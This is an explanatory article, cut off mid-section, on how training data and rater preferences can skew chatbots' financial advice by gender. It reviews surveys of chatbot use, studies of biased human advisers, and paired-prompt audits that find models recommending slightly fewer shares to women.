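# Bias in AI-generated financial advice: how training data can skew it and what audits can detect

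## How chatbots give financial advice and what bias in it means

Many people now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT how much to save and where to invest. Each chatbot runs on a large language model ("model" for short), a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Bias in a model's financial advice can mean several things, and the simplest case depends on a single word.

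In an invented example, someone asks a chatbot, "I am a 30-year-old man with a steady job and $20,000 saved for retirement. How should I split it between shares and bonds?" The model suggests 80% in a broad share fund and 20% in bonds. When someone else sends the same message with "woman" in place of "man", the model suggests 70% and 30%. A paired-prompt audit sends such pairs of messages and compares the answers. The stated identity, "man" or "woman", is called a label.

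### Where the answer comes from

Developers build a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they collect text such as web pages, books, forum posts and news articles, and have the model guess the next word of each passage. After each round of guesses, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the correct words more likely. After trillions of words, the model can plausibly continue almost any text. It has learned patterns, such as what tends to follow a question about pensions in a given type of publication for a given type of reader, without developers writing rules about topics like bonds.

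A model that has only been pretrained might continue a question about pensions with another question about pensions. Post-training teaches it to answer. Developers show it examples of good replies, then have people or other models rate competing replies, and adjust it towards the ones that scored well. This stage shapes much of a chatbot's manner, including its caution and its reminders to see a professional. Raters can reward a model for treating men and women alike, but they can also reward answers that sound considerate, which may include a more cautious plan for a woman. Post-training may therefore reduce a bias left over from pretraining, leave it unchanged or add a new one, and only testing the finished model can show which.

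The model writes its reply piece by piece, and any word in the prompt can affect any piece of the reply. If the prompt contains "woman" and "$20,000", nothing marks which of the two is financially relevant. The choice of words is also partly random, so the same prompt sent twice might return 80% and then 75%. A single pair like the one above would therefore prove very little, and a careful auditor sends each version many times.

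Unlike a chatbot, a robo-adviser applies a fixed rule. It is an automated investment service that gives the client a set questionnaire (age, goal, years until the client needs the money, likely reaction to a loss), turns the answers into a score and picks the matching portfolio from a short list. The same answers always give the same portfolio, and an examiner can read the rule. If the questionnaire doesn't ask about gender, gender cannot directly affect the result.

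Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) also point out in *AI Financial Advice* that firms design robo-advisers to improve households' financial decisions, while general-purpose chatbots have no such specific aim. The researchers asked 1,000 Americans to write the messages they would send to a chatbot about their own money. The descriptions of their finances averaged 43 words, and only 34% mentioned a dollar amount. A robo-adviser's form would not go through with that much missing, but a chatbot will usually answer anyway, filling the gaps with assumptions. Bobbi Rebell, a financial planner quoted by Morga (2026) in *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice*, complained that "it's not asking you all the questions." It seems likely that the less information a prompt contains, the more a stray detail such as gender can affect the answer, though this is an inference from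 how models work.

Some of those gaps are closing, because some users can now give ChatGPT more than a typed message. *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, May 2026) announced that some US subscribers could connect their bank and investment accounts to the chatbot. ChatGPT can also save "financial memories" of their goals and debts for later conversations. OpenAI adds that ChatGPT "is not a replacement for professional financial advice".

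### The equity share, and what theory recommends

Researchers often summarise investment advice by the equity share, the percentage of a person's investments held in shares or share funds. In one example, Choukhmane and colleagues simulated a 26-year-old who earns $68,810 and has $24,380 in savings, of which $6,442 is in share funds, giving an equity share of 26%. They prompted GPT-5.2, OpenAI's latest model when they ran their analysis, with a real respondent's questions about how to go out more without sacrificing savings and where to put money as interest rates fell. The model recommended an emergency fund, automatic investing of perhaps 15–25% of gross pay, cheap index funds for long-term money and a separate account named "FUN". The researchers used a second model to convert this advice into dollar amounts, with $12,445 of new money going into share funds and $5,400 into bonds. A year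 later, the simulated saver's equity share was 45%.

The percentage held in shares matters because shares have tended to return more than bonds over long periods, though with much bigger swings, and the difference compounds. The invented pair can illustrate this if we assume that shares earn 6% a year after inflation and bonds 2%. With 80% in shares, the man's $20,000 would grow by 5.2% a year to about $118,000 at 65. With 70% in shares, the woman's would grow by 4.8% a year to about $103,000, an eighth less. Even a gap of 2 percentage points, 80% against 78%, would cost her about $3,000.

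The extra return on shares compensates investors for risk, so a portfolio with more in shares isn't always better. Somebody who needs the money in three years, or who would sell everything in a crash, may well be better off with less in them.

Economists' usual yardstick here is life-cycle theory. Its view of saving starts from the idea that people prefer steady spending to plenty followed by want. They should therefore save while they earn well and spend the money down in retirement, and because anyone can lose a job, they should also keep a buffer they can reach quickly. For shares, the starting point is a formula that the economist Robert Merton derived in 1969:

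equity share = (expected return on shares − return on safe assets) ÷ (risk aversion × variance of share returns)

Risk aversion measures how much a person dislikes swings in wealth, and variance measures how big the swings are. If shares beat safe assets by 4 percentage points a year, with a variance of 0.04 and a risk aversion of 2.5, the recommended portion of wealth to hold in shares is 0.04 ÷ (2.5 × 0.04), or 40%.

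The formula leaves out age, which later models bring in through wages. A young worker's largest asset is decades of future pay, which for most people behaves more like a bond than like a share, and the 40% applies to everything a person has, including future pay. Suppose the 30-year-old has future pay worth $800,000 in today's money as well as the $20,000 in savings. Forty per cent of the total is $328,000, which is far more than the savings, so all of the savings should go into shares. At 60 the same person might have $500,000 saved and $200,000 of pay still to come. Forty per cent of that total is $280,000, or 56% of the savings. This produces the textbook pattern of a high equity share early in life that falls later. GPT-5.2's advice roughly followed this pattern, as Choukhmane and colleagues found that its recommended equity shares averaged around 65% and declined after about age 45.

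The formula doesn't include gender either. Gender could matter only as a proxy for something else, such as life expectancy, career earnings or appetite for risk, and people disagree about whether any of these can justify different advice.

### Three things that people call bias

**Unequal treatment** means giving different advice to people who are alike in every financial respect. The opening example shows this bias, and human advisers have a record of it with women clients. An auditor can test for it without deciding what good advice is. The auditor doesn't need to know whether 80% or 70% is right for a 30-year-old with $20,000, only whether the answer changes when the label does.

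**Poor fit** is advice that suits one group worse than another, and it can occur even when everyone gets the same advice. Suppose a model told every user to invest 15% of gross pay through an employer's retirement plan. A paired-prompt audit would find nothing wrong, but the advice might suit a salaried engineer well and be close to useless to a cleaner with irregular hours, no plan at work and rent that takes half their pay. Professionals call the missing quality suitability, meaning that advice must fit the client's needs, means and tolerance for risk. An auditor needs a standard of good advice to measure suitability, and life-cycle theory provides only part of one. Correcting poor fit can also conflict with equal treatment, since a model that tailors its advice to groups will give their members different answers.

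**Product tilt** is a lean towards certain companies, funds or countries that affects every user. Fewer than 3% of the people whom Choukhmane and colleagues surveyed named a specific ticker (the short code of a traded investment) in their prompts. Yet products from the fund company Vanguard appeared in 7% of GPT-5.2's answers, the fund brand iShares in 3.4%, and cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin in 1.9%. These counts do not establish favouritism, because Vanguard and iShares are both very large sellers of low-cost index funds and many human experts would name them too. To identify a tilt, an auditor needs to compare the counts with a benchmark, such as each product's market share or cost. A tilt in a popular model could affect the savings of millions of people, whereas a human adviser who favours one fund reaches a few hundred clients. Comparing the answers given to men and women would not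 reveal the tilt, because both sets would contain it.

### How many people ask chatbots about money

Published estimates of the share of people who use chatbots for financial advice range from 7% to 56%. Most of the spread seems to come from differences in whom the pollsters counted and what they counted as use.

The 18% figure that the press often repeats comes from a 2026 poll by Gallup and Edward Jones, a financial services firm whose business is human advice. InvestmentNews' *AI told this client when to retire. Mission Wealth's advisors disagreed* (2026) reported it as 18% of US adults. Gallup's own write-up, Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, gives it as 18% of adults who had sought financial guidance from any source in the past year. Three-quarters of adults had done so, which makes the figure about 14% of all adults.

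At the high end, J.D. Power's *As More U.S. Consumers Struggle with Rising Prices*, a market-research article aimed at banks, put the share of consumers who had used AI for "financial advice or information" in the past three months at 51%. That category is broad, since looking up what an index fund is would count. A bigger problem is that the 51% may not be a share of all consumers. In the slides from that survey, J.D. Power's *How Consumers Are Leveraging AI in Financial Services* (2025), only 51% of consumers use AI tools to find information or answer questions, yet 90% are shown as using them for shopping. Both figures can be right only if the follow-up questions went to AI users alone. The slides do not state the base, but if the money question went to the same group, the true figure is 51% of 51%, or about 26% of consumers.

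Broader surveys support the lower reading. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey funded mainly by The Pew Charitable Trusts, found that about half of US adults used chatbots for any purpose in February 2026. A few months earlier, Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026) put use of any AI tool in the past three months at 55%. For half of all adults to ask AI about money, almost every AI user would have to do so.

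J.D. Power provided the best evidence on the effect of question wording. Two months after the 51% result, it asked another 4,000 consumers where they typically seek financial advice, with AI as one source among several. *U.S. Consumers Increasingly Turn to Non-Bank Sources for Financial Advice* reported that 14% named AI. The lowest figure also comes from a question about advice alone. Walster and Waters reported in *The Early Adopters*, written for the nonprofit Financial Health Network, that 7% had used a chatbot for financial advice in 2025, up from 3% in 2024.

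The British figure of 56% comes from Lloyds Banking Group and is probably high because the question was broad. According to TechRepublic's *Brits Bank on AI* (2025), it covers a whole year and includes budgeting, saving and "seeking information about money". Finextra's *28m Brits use AI tools to help manage their money* adds that Lloyds polled people by phone and in person as well as online, so an internet-only sample cannot explain the result. Choukhmane and colleagues rely on Lloyds and J.D. Power when they write that around half of adults in the two countries use AI for financial guidance. Their own survey gave 48%, but they recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take online studies, and its users are probably more comfortable with new software than the average adult.

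| Source | Behind the survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemp | Gallup and Edward Jones | 5,075 US adults aged 21 and over, March–April 2026 | AI as a source of guidance, past year | 18% of guidance-seekers, about 14% of all |
| J.D. Power | J.D. Power | 4,000 US consumers, July 2025 | Advice or information, past 3 months | 51%, probably of AI users only |
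| J.D. Power | J.D. Power | 4,000 US consumers, September 2025 | AI as a typical source of advice | 14% |
| Walster and Waters | Financial Health Network | US consumers, 2025 | Chatbot for financial advice | 7% |
| TechRepublic | Lloyds Banking Group | UK adults, 2025 | Budgeting, saving or information, past year | 56% |
| Choukhmane and colleagues | University researchers | About 1,000 US adults on Prolific | Advice or information, past 3 months | 48% |

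The best-supported estimate is that about one in seven US adults, or more than 30 million people, seek financial guidance from AI in a year. A quarter is plausible if looking up financial information counts. By OpenAI's own count, given at a product launch, more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about money.

The users are mostly young. In the Gallup poll, about a quarter of guidance-seekers under 47 had used AI, against 7% of baby boomers. It is less clear whether users are also poorer. Walster and Waters found slightly more use among people with high incomes, at 9% against 5–6% for everyone else. Kemp found more use among the financially stressed, at 21% against 15% for people whose finances supported the life they wanted. The gap between these two groups was much larger for professional advice, and in the opposite direction. Gallup's *Money and Meaning* (2026), the full report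 on the same poll, shows that 60% of the comfortable group had consulted a financial adviser in the past year, against 14% of the stressed group. The people under most strain are therefore also the least likely to have a professional check what a chatbot tells them.

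## How past financial text and practice could skew the advice

A check by a professional would not always remove bias, because human advisers have often given different advice to clients with the same finances. The studies below that compare groups of clients compare women with men, so they don't show how advisers treat clients of different races or incomes. The studies are relevant to chatbots because models learn from what people have written about money. But a bias in a bank branch can reach a chatbot only through several steps, any of which could fail.

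### How human advisers have treated women and men

Since 2010, German law has required bank advisers to write minutes of every advisory meeting, including what they recommended and why. Bucher-Koenen, Hackethal and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Differences in Financial Advice*, used the minutes of about 27,000 meetings at one large German bank. They found that advisers were more likely to recommend expensive in-house funds to women and less likely to give them a discount on sales fees. The detailed figures here come from their 2021 working paper of the same title.

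Some of the raw difference reflects what clients told the bank, since the women had lower recorded risk tolerance than the men. The researchers compared clients with the same recorded risk tolerance and similar wealth, age and occupation, and allowed for differences between individual advisers. The funds recommended to women still had a slightly lower equity share, by 1.59 percentage points against an average of 48%.

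Women were also 3 percentage points more likely to be recommended one of the bank's own balanced funds, which mix shares and bonds and had higher fees than outside funds of similar risk. The researchers estimated that a client who invested €10,000 in the most popular of these funds would have about €1,455 less after ten years than one who invested in a mix of average-cost share and bond funds. Averaged over all women, including those who don't buy the fund, a 3-point higher chance of buying it would cost about €44 each.

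Advisers could waive some or all of the upfront fee on a fund, and did so for about a quarter of purchases. Women were 2 percentage points less likely to get this discount on the same fund. A preference for simple, hands-off products can't explain why women paid more for an identical product. It might explain why advisers steered them towards balanced funds, since women in a client survey were more likely than men to say that delegating financial decisions was a relief. Bucher-Koenen and colleagues think that advisers treat gender as a sign of how much a client knows, and offer worse terms to people who seem unlikely to notice. In support of this, women who did well on questions about finance were more likely to reject the advice, while men who did well were not. That test used a much smaller sample of at most 485 clients.

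Researchers can't rule out every difference between clients using bank records, so some have run experiments instead. Bhattacharya, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Do Women Receive Worse Financial Advice?*, sent trained undercover clients on 463 visits to all 65 local advisory firms in Hong Kong. Men and women followed the same script and played the same eight roles, which differed in risk tolerance, confidence and interest in foreign investments. The researchers counted advice as poor if the adviser recommended only individual risky securities, such as shares in single companies. Such advice exposes the client to the risk that a few firms do badly, which a broad fund would remove without lowering the expected return.

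At financial planning firms, 14 of the 38 women's visits (37%) ended with this poor advice, compared with 5 of the 37 men's (14%). Advisers there also recommended only local securities in 45% of women's visits and 24% of men's, though the statistical evidence for that gap was weaker. With so few visits, the true gaps could be much smaller or larger. At securities firms, which keep the whole commission on each trade, the advice was worse on average but about equally bad for both sexes, with 43% of women and 39% of men hearing only about individual securities. A conflict of interest alone therefore doesn't seem to produce a gender gap. The researchers attribute the gap at planning firms to planners both gaining from poor advice and expecting women to be less likely to spot it.

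The direction of the bias also differed. German advisers recommended slightly less risk to women, while Hong Kong planners were more likely to recommend that women take a kind of risk that earns no reward, especially women who presented themselves as confident or risk-tolerant. It is therefore too simple to say that human advisers are too cautious with women.

In *Gender Differences in Pension Investment*, Curi, Dibiasi and colleagues (2026) studied pension advisers at a publicly funded, nonprofit service in northern Italy. The advisers earned fixed fees, so they had little to gain from selling one product over another. They read descriptions of fictional 25-year-old clients that were identical except for gender. They were 22 percentage points less likely to recommend a share-focused pension plan to the women, although they recommended the same contributions. By the researchers' rough calculation,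 a woman who followed this advice would on average retire with 13.4% less than an identical man.

The advisers did not think the women were more cautious or knew less about finance, and the gap remained after the researchers controlled for their answers to questions about both. The researchers then told a random half of the advisers that an earlier pilot had found a gender bias, and presented a second client to everyone. The gap disappeared only among the advisers who had been told. At the end of the survey the researchers told the rest, and the gap in real clients' choices was about 60% smaller over the next five months than over the previous five. This second result is weaker evidence because no uninformed advisers remained for comparison, but the researchers found no similar drop in earlier years.

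Curi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by d'Astous, Gemmo and Michaud that also used fictional clients but found no economically meaningful gender gap. The size of the bias evidently depends on the country, the advisers and the product.

Men get poor advice too. In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained auditors to advisers and gave the auditors different portfolios, some sensible and some not. Advisers often encouraged clients to chase funds with high recent returns. They also pushed actively managed funds, which charge more, even when the client already had a diversified, low-fee portfolio. The researchers did not design the audit to study gender, but Bhattacharya and colleagues note that its advisers discouraged women from buying active or international funds and encouraged them to keep more in assets that are easy to sell. Avoiding the active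 funds may well have saved the women money.

Advice can also reflect advisers' own tastes. Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025) surveyed 190 private-bank advisers in Western Europe for *Financial advice behavior* and found that those who held more shares tended to have clients who did too. The pattern weakened with age and experience.

Even well-meaning advisers can misjudge what a particular client wants. Eyting, Hett and colleagues, in *Unintended Discrimination in Financial Advice*, conclude that advisers rely too much on stereotypes about groups and too little on each person's own risk preferences. Under the study's registered plan (Eyting, Hett and Laudenbach, 2025), clients answer a standard risk questionnaire and use an interactive simulation to choose how much of a portfolio to put at risk. Advisers see a profile of each client and recommend a portfolio, which the researchers compare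 with the client's own choice. This measures poor fit as well as unequal treatment, since an adviser could recommend the same average risk to men and women but understand one group's wishes less well. According to the researchers' summary, professional experience and individual risk assessments can substantially reduce the problem.

### What a model could learn from this record

Pretraining draws on published text, so a model could pick up advisers' habits from the guides they write, articles that quote them, marketing for the funds they sell, and forum posts in which clients repeat their advice. It is unlikely to learn these habits from records of the meetings themselves, because the German minutes are in a bank's files and a conversation in a Hong Kong office leaves little public trace.

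Published writing may be more or less biased than the meetings. A columnist can't see the reader and may give everyone the same advice, but a magazine for women might run articles on household budgeting while a magazine for men runs articles on share-picking. The web also holds many articles that urge women to invest more, and news about studies like those above. A model trained on enough of that writing could recommend more shares to women than to men. The adviser studies make a bias in models plausible, but none of them measured published text, so we can't use them to predict the size or direction of that bias.

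The text could bias the answers in at least four ways. More than one can operate at once, and they need different remedies.

### Learned associations between groups and products

The most direct way training text can skew advice is through word associations, which require no reasoning about the client. Suppose that passages about women and money contain "security" and "savings" more often than passages about men, which more often contain "growth" and "shares". Pretraining would strengthen these associations in the model. If a user then wrote "I am a 30-year-old woman", words such as "balanced" would become slightly more likely in the reply, and words such as "growth" slightly less likely.

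A small shift in wording can then change how much the model recommends putting in shares. In an invented example, a model advising a man calls its suggested portfolio "balanced" 25% of the time, "growth" 25% of the time, and something else the rest of the time. For a woman, the first two figures are 30% and 20%. Replies that contain "balanced" usually recommend 60% in shares, those that contain "growth" usually recommend 80%, and the others average 70%. The average recommendation is therefore 70% in shares for the man and 69% for the woman. No single reply would look odd, and an auditor would need a great many replies to find the gap.

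Even accurate, unprejudiced text can skew the advice. "Women hold fewer shares than men" is true on average in many countries, but it describes what women do and gives no reason to recommend fewer shares to a woman who asks for advice. Pretraining has no step that separates descriptions from recommendations. A model may still learn the distinction, since many writers make it clearly, but developers can't assume that it will.

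Baeckström and Matkovskyy found that irrelevant details about a human adviser did affect one model's advice. They gave ChatGPT and Google's Gemini the same ten fictional clients that the human advisers in their study had assessed. Some of the prompts also described one of those advisers, including the adviser's own portfolio. With these details included, Gemini was more likely to recommend the riskiest portfolios when the adviser held more shares. Without them, the effect nearly disappeared. ChatGPT showed almost no such effect with either version of the prompt. The experiment concerned advisers' details rather than clients' gender, but it shows that some models are more susceptible to irrelevant information than others.

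### Filling in missing facts from group averages

A model can also treat men and women differently because it uses gender to estimate something relevant. Economists call this statistical discrimination, which means treating a person as an average member of their group. It requires no dislike of the group, and Bhattacharya and colleagues prefer this explanation for their Hong Kong results.

People often leave basic facts about their money out of their messages to chatbots, which leaves the chatbot to guess. If a message doesn't give the person's risk tolerance, the model's answer will reflect whatever risk tolerance usually goes with the details the message does include. The model could fill in a missing income the same way, or even invent a figure for the person's wealth.

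Suppose that advisers recommend shares to 80% of risk-tolerant clients and 30% of cautious ones, whether they are men or women. Suppose also that 60% of men and 40% of women are risk-tolerant. These advisers treat men and women with the same preferences identically, but the overall shares differ:

Men: (60% × 80%) + (40% × 30%) = 60%

Women: (40% × 80%) + (60% × 30%) = 50%

A model trained on these cases and given only a client's gender will recommend shares to 60% of men and 50% of women. This 10-point gap arises entirely because the prompt omits the client's risk tolerance. If the prompt states it, the model can use the 80% or 30% rate directly, and the gap disappears.

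Now suppose that the advisers also recommend shares to women 5 percentage points less often than to men at each level of risk tolerance. Stating risk tolerance would not remove this second gap.

| What the model knows | Men | Women, no markdown | Women, 5-point markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender only | 60% | 50% | 45% |
| Gender, and that the client is risk-tolerant | 80% | 80% | 75% |
| Gender, and that the client is cautious | 30% | 30% | 25% |

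The Italian advisers resemble the case in the right-hand column, since they recommended share-focused plans to women less often than to men, even when they considered the women no more cautious. A model could learn associations that produce the same pattern.

The two columns suggest a simple test: add the client's risk tolerance to the prompt and see whether a gap between men and women remains. The test works less well if stated risk tolerance is unreliable. Suppose the advisers who apply no markdown sense each client's true risk tolerance in conversation, but the written record of it is wrong one time in five. Of 100 men, 48 are risk-tolerant and recorded as such, and another 8 are cautious but recorded as risk-tolerant. Of 100 women, the numbers are 32 and 12. A "risk-tolerant" label is therefore right for 86% of the men who have it but only 73% of the women. A model trained on these records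 would recommend shares to about 73% of the men with that label and 66% of the women.

A gap of 6 or 7 points therefore remains even though no adviser marked anyone down. It is still unequal treatment, but better questions about risk would shrink it, while they would not reduce a true markdown. Bucher-Koenen and colleagues faced the same difficulty because the bank recorded risk tolerance on a scale with only four levels. For some clients they could use a separate seven-point rating, and the results barely changed, so a poor measure of risk is a less likely explanation for their gap.

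Group averages in the text may also be wrong. If financial writing gives the impression that 70% of men and 30% of women are risk-tolerant, the model in the example would recommend shares to 65% of men and 45% of women, doubling the gap. Eyting and colleagues describe this error in human advisers, who give too much weight to the stereotype and too little to the person.

### Favouring what writers mention most

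Some products, companies and countries appear in financial writing far more often than others. If thousands of articles about retirement name the same fund, a model trained on them becomes more likely to name it when writing about retirement, which tilts its advice toward that fund. The model may do this without having compared the fund's fees with those of other funds.

Successful companies often get more press coverage, and success is partly luck. Imagine 100 companies with identical prospects. Over ten years, ten of them do very well by chance and get 50 articles each, while the other 90 get two each. The lucky ten then account for 500 of the 680 articles, or 74%. A model asked to suggest a promising company would probably name one of them, even though their prospects are no better than the others'. The same could happen with countries. If a country's shares did well in the years before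 the training data ends, the data will contain many explanations of why they did well and few warnings that the gains might stop.

Human advisers have similar habits. Mullainathan and colleagues found that the advisers they audited encouraged clients to chase past returns. In 39% of the Hong Kong visits, advisers recommended only local securities. At the German bank, ten products, seven of them the bank's own, made up 40% of all purchase recommendations. A model may learn from marketing by companies that earn commissions, even though it earns none itself.

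Some mentions are criticism. A model might be less likely to recommend a fund that appears in 1,000 warnings about high fees, so an auditor who wants to explain a tilt would need to know what writers said about a product as well as how often they named it. The most mentioned product may also be a good one. Financial writers favor cheap index funds largely because they are cheap, so a model that copies this preference may give better advice than many of the human advisers above.

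### Rewarding what raters prefer

The last route is post-training. A rater might compare two replies to a 30-year-old woman with $20,000 in savings. One recommends putting 80% in shares. The other recommends 60%, spends a paragraph on how upsetting losses can be and suggests seeing a professional. If the rater prefers the second, the developer's algorithm makes the model more likely to give similar replies. A rater who sees the same two replies to a man might choose the first.

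Even a slight average preference among raters can become a consistent tendency in the model, because post-training repeatedly pushes it towards responses that score better. Most raters can't check whether a portfolio suits someone, but they can judge whether a reply is clear and sounds responsible, and cautious advice tends to sound responsible. The harm from taking too little risk is easy to miss because it appears decades later as a smaller pension.

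Baeckström and Matkovskyy found some evidence that AI models are generally cautious. They asked human advisers and models to choose one of seven portfolios for each fictional client, with 1 the safest and 7 the riskiest. The advisers averaged 3.68. When the prompts described only the client, ChatGPT averaged 0.19 lower and Gemini 1.15 lower. The researchers estimate that moving one step down the scale reduces the expected return by about 1 percentage point a year.

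The models gave safer advice on average than the professional advisers did, so they were probably not simply copying them. Post-training is a plausible cause, but the experiment can't confirm it because the researchers tested only finished models. The human advisers answered in 2019 and 2020 and worked with very wealthy clients, who can take more risk than most savers. Text written for ordinary households may be more cautious than private bankers are, so pretraining alone could explain the difference.

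A model that recommends 10 percentage points less in shares to everyone is more cautious but still treats men and women equally, though its advice may suit young savers badly. Raters could create a gender gap only by preferring different replies for men and women, or by rewarding the model for adapting its answers to details such as gender. They could also reduce a gap if the developer told them to mark down any unjustified difference between groups, which might remove an association the model picked up in pretraining.

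### What would prove a route

A paired-prompt audit can show that a model treats men and women differently, but not what caused the difference. Researchers have four main methods for tracing the cause, all of which require access to the training text, earlier versions of the model, or both.

**Searching the training text** is the simplest test. A researcher could collect passages that advise a man or a woman on investing, record what each recommends, and compare the gap between advice to men and advice to women with the same gap in the model's answers. This requires a model whose training text is public, such as OLMo, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. The companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude do not publish theirs. A match would suggest that the model learned its bias from these passages, though it might have learned it from others that the search missed, such as fiction in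 which husbands handle the investments. A stronger test would check, across many groups and products, whether the largest gaps in the text match the largest gaps in the answers.

One way to **trace an answer to particular documents** is to search the training text for passages that match parts of the answer word for word. OLMoTrace, released by the Allen Institute in 2025, does this. It works well for a distinctive phrase or a copied fact, but is less useful for a figure like "70% in shares", which might appear in thousands of unrelated documents. Other methods estimate how much each document affected the probability of a given answer, even if the document shares no wording with it. These estimates are approximate and take a lot of computation. A bias of a few percentage points may also come from small contributions by millions of documents, in which case no short list of documents would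 explain it.

**Comparing the model before and after post-training** would separate the effect of raters' preferences from that of everything learned earlier. If the gap between men and women is 6 percentage points before post-training and 2 points after it, pretraining created the gap and post-training removed most of it. If the gap is zero before and 4 points after, post-training created it. A model that has only been pretrained may not answer questions, so the researcher has to write the start of a document instead, such as an adviser's letter to a client that breaks off just before the recommendation, and use the same letter for both versions of the model.

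**Retraining on altered text** would give the best evidence because it is a real experiment. A researcher could copy a set of financial documents and, in the copy, rewrite half of the passages about women to be about men and half of those about men to be about women, changing nothing else. The researcher would then train several models on each version, since training is partly random. If the gender gap is reliably smaller in the models trained on the altered copy, the original text caused at least part of it. Training a large model from scratch costs far too much for most universities. They could use a small model or further train an existing one, but the results might not hold for the largest commercial models.

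Computer scientists have used versions of this last method on other social biases. They swapped "he" and "she" in the training text of earlier, much smaller language systems, which made the systems less likely to assume that a doctor was a man and a nurse a woman. Financial advice is harder to test because the bias may be in a number several paragraphs into a reply rather than in a single pronoun.

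No published study appears to have used any of these four methods to explain a bias in financial advice. Baeckström and Matkovskyy write that models tend to inherit stereotypes from their training data, but they cite earlier research for this and did not examine training data themselves. The four routes are therefore still hypotheses about financial advice, though each is consistent with how models work. For the commercial chatbots that most people use, only the developers have the training text and earlier model versions needed to test these hypotheses fully.

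## Experiments that change only the stated gender, race or caste

Researchers who can't see a model's training text can still measure how the finished model treats people, and many use paired-prompt audits like the one in the opening example. These audits have found that models tend to recommend slightly fewer shares to women than to men. The evidence on race is thinner and less consistent. The largest gaps so far are in models' assumptions about how much money people have, rather than in their advice on where to put it.

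### How a paired-prompt audit works

The method comes from field experiments on hiring. If a company's records show that it interviews more white applicants than Black ones, the company can reply that the white applicants were better qualified, and the records alone may not show whether that is true. Researchers avoided this problem by inventing the applicants. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (who later worked on one of the audits of human advisers described above) sent nearly 5,000 invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. They gave each CV, at random, a name common among either white or Black Americans. Employers called back 9.7% of the applicants with white names and 6.5% of those with Black names. Because the names were assigned at random, differences in qualifications could not explain the gap.

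An auditor can test a chatbot in much the same way:

1. Write a base prompt that describes a client's finances and asks a question, such as how to split $20,000 between shares and bonds.
2. Make two copies that differ only in the label, such as "man" and "woman".
3. Send each copy many times. Each message goes into a new conversation with the chatbot's memory switched off, so that earlier answers can't affect later ones. It also helps to mix the order, because developers sometimes update chatbots without notice. If all the "man" prompts went out on Monday and all the "woman" prompts on Friday, an update on Wednesday could look like a gender gap.
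4. Turn each reply into a number. The prompt can ask for a percentage, or a person or a second model can read the reply and extract one.
5. Average the numbers for each label and subtract one average from the other.

The label effect is the change in advice caused by changing only the stated gender, race or caste in a prompt. If the advice averages 74% in shares for "man" prompts and 72% for "woman" prompts, the label effect is 2 percentage points. A careful auditor repeats the test with other base prompts, since a gap for a 30-year-old with $20,000 might not exist for a 60-year-old with $500,000.

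The label effect is causal because only the label and chance can make the two sets of replies differ. With enough replies, chance mostly averages out, so the label must account for the remaining difference. The model receives exactly the same text in both cases apart from one word. Experiments on human advisers can't match the two sides so closely. In the Hong Kong audit, the undercover men and women followed the same script, but they had different faces, voices and manners, and an adviser could have reacted to any of these.

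The result applies only to the label tested, in prompts like the ones the auditor sent. Few people who ask about index funds begin by stating their gender, and a model might treat "I am a woman" as a hint that the user wants advice tailored to women. Many users reveal their identity indirectly, through a name or an occupation. Men and women may also ask different questions, which prompts that differ only in stated gender can't capture.

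### Slightly fewer shares for women

In *The Worth of a “Wo”*, Foltyn and Olsson (2026) tested 33 widely used models from five vendors with prompts that differed only in the word "man" or "woman". On average, the models advised women to put 1.8 percentage points less into share funds. The gap persisted across vendors, in both older and newer models, and in both simpler and more complex ones.

The pattern probably has a cause that the companies share, whether similar training text or similar preferences among raters, because a fault in one company's product could not make it so consistent. The result also suggests that making models more capable won't by itself close the gap.

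The difference is close in size to the 1.59-point gap at the German bank. This may be a coincidence, since the German researchers studied real clients and adjusted for many differences between them. A test that records only the percentage in share funds would miss costs such as the higher fees the German women paid.

A gap of 1.8 points makes little difference in any one year. If shares earn 4 percentage points a year more than bonds, moving 1.8% of a portfolio from shares to bonds lowers its return by 0.018 × 4, or 0.072 percentage points a year. Suppose that a man invests $20,000 with 70% in shares and a woman invests the same sum with 68.2%. With the returns assumed earlier (6% for shares and 2% for bonds, after inflation), their savings after 40 years would be:

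Man: $20,000 × 1.048⁴⁰ ≈ $130,500

Woman: $20,000 × 1.04728⁴⁰ ≈ $126,900

She would have about 2.7% less. If they each paid in the same amount every year instead, she would have about 1.7% less, because most of the money would have less time to grow.

Some women may lose more than the average suggests. Chatbots tend to recommend holding a round percentage in shares, such as 60% or 70%. In a hypothetical example, an average gap of 1.8 points could arise if 82 women in 100 got the same advice as a man and the other 18 were advised to hold 10 points less. Each of those 18 would end up with about 14% less after 40 years if she followed the advice throughout.

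Foltyn and Olsson also gave the models more information about the investor, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. The narrowing fits the idea that models use gender to fill in missing facts. The remaining gap could be a markdown like the Italian pension advisers', or the longer prompts might still have left out something relevant.

This finding gives users a reason to include more financial detail in their prompts. Most people include little, so tests that use full financial profiles may understate the gap that most users face.

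In another test, described by MIT Sloan, MIT's business school, researchers added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to otherwise identical prompts, and the model also recommended less in shares to women. The researchers thought the model might be making reasonable guesses about people's preferences or circumstances, or repeating biased patterns from its training data. They suggested that if it is guessing, it should ideally tell the user. A woman who read "I have assumed that you prefer less risk" could correct the assumption, which she would have no reason to suspect if she read only "68% in shares".

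### Seven chatbots and three households

An average over 33 models can also hide one chatbot that behaves very differently from the others. In the June 2026 *Journal of Financial Planning*, Swarn Chatterjee, Brenda Cude and Gianni Nicolini compared seven chatbots individually and varied the stated race as well as the stated gender in their prompts. According to Quartz (2026), they used the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity, and sent all the prompts within one week in August 2025.

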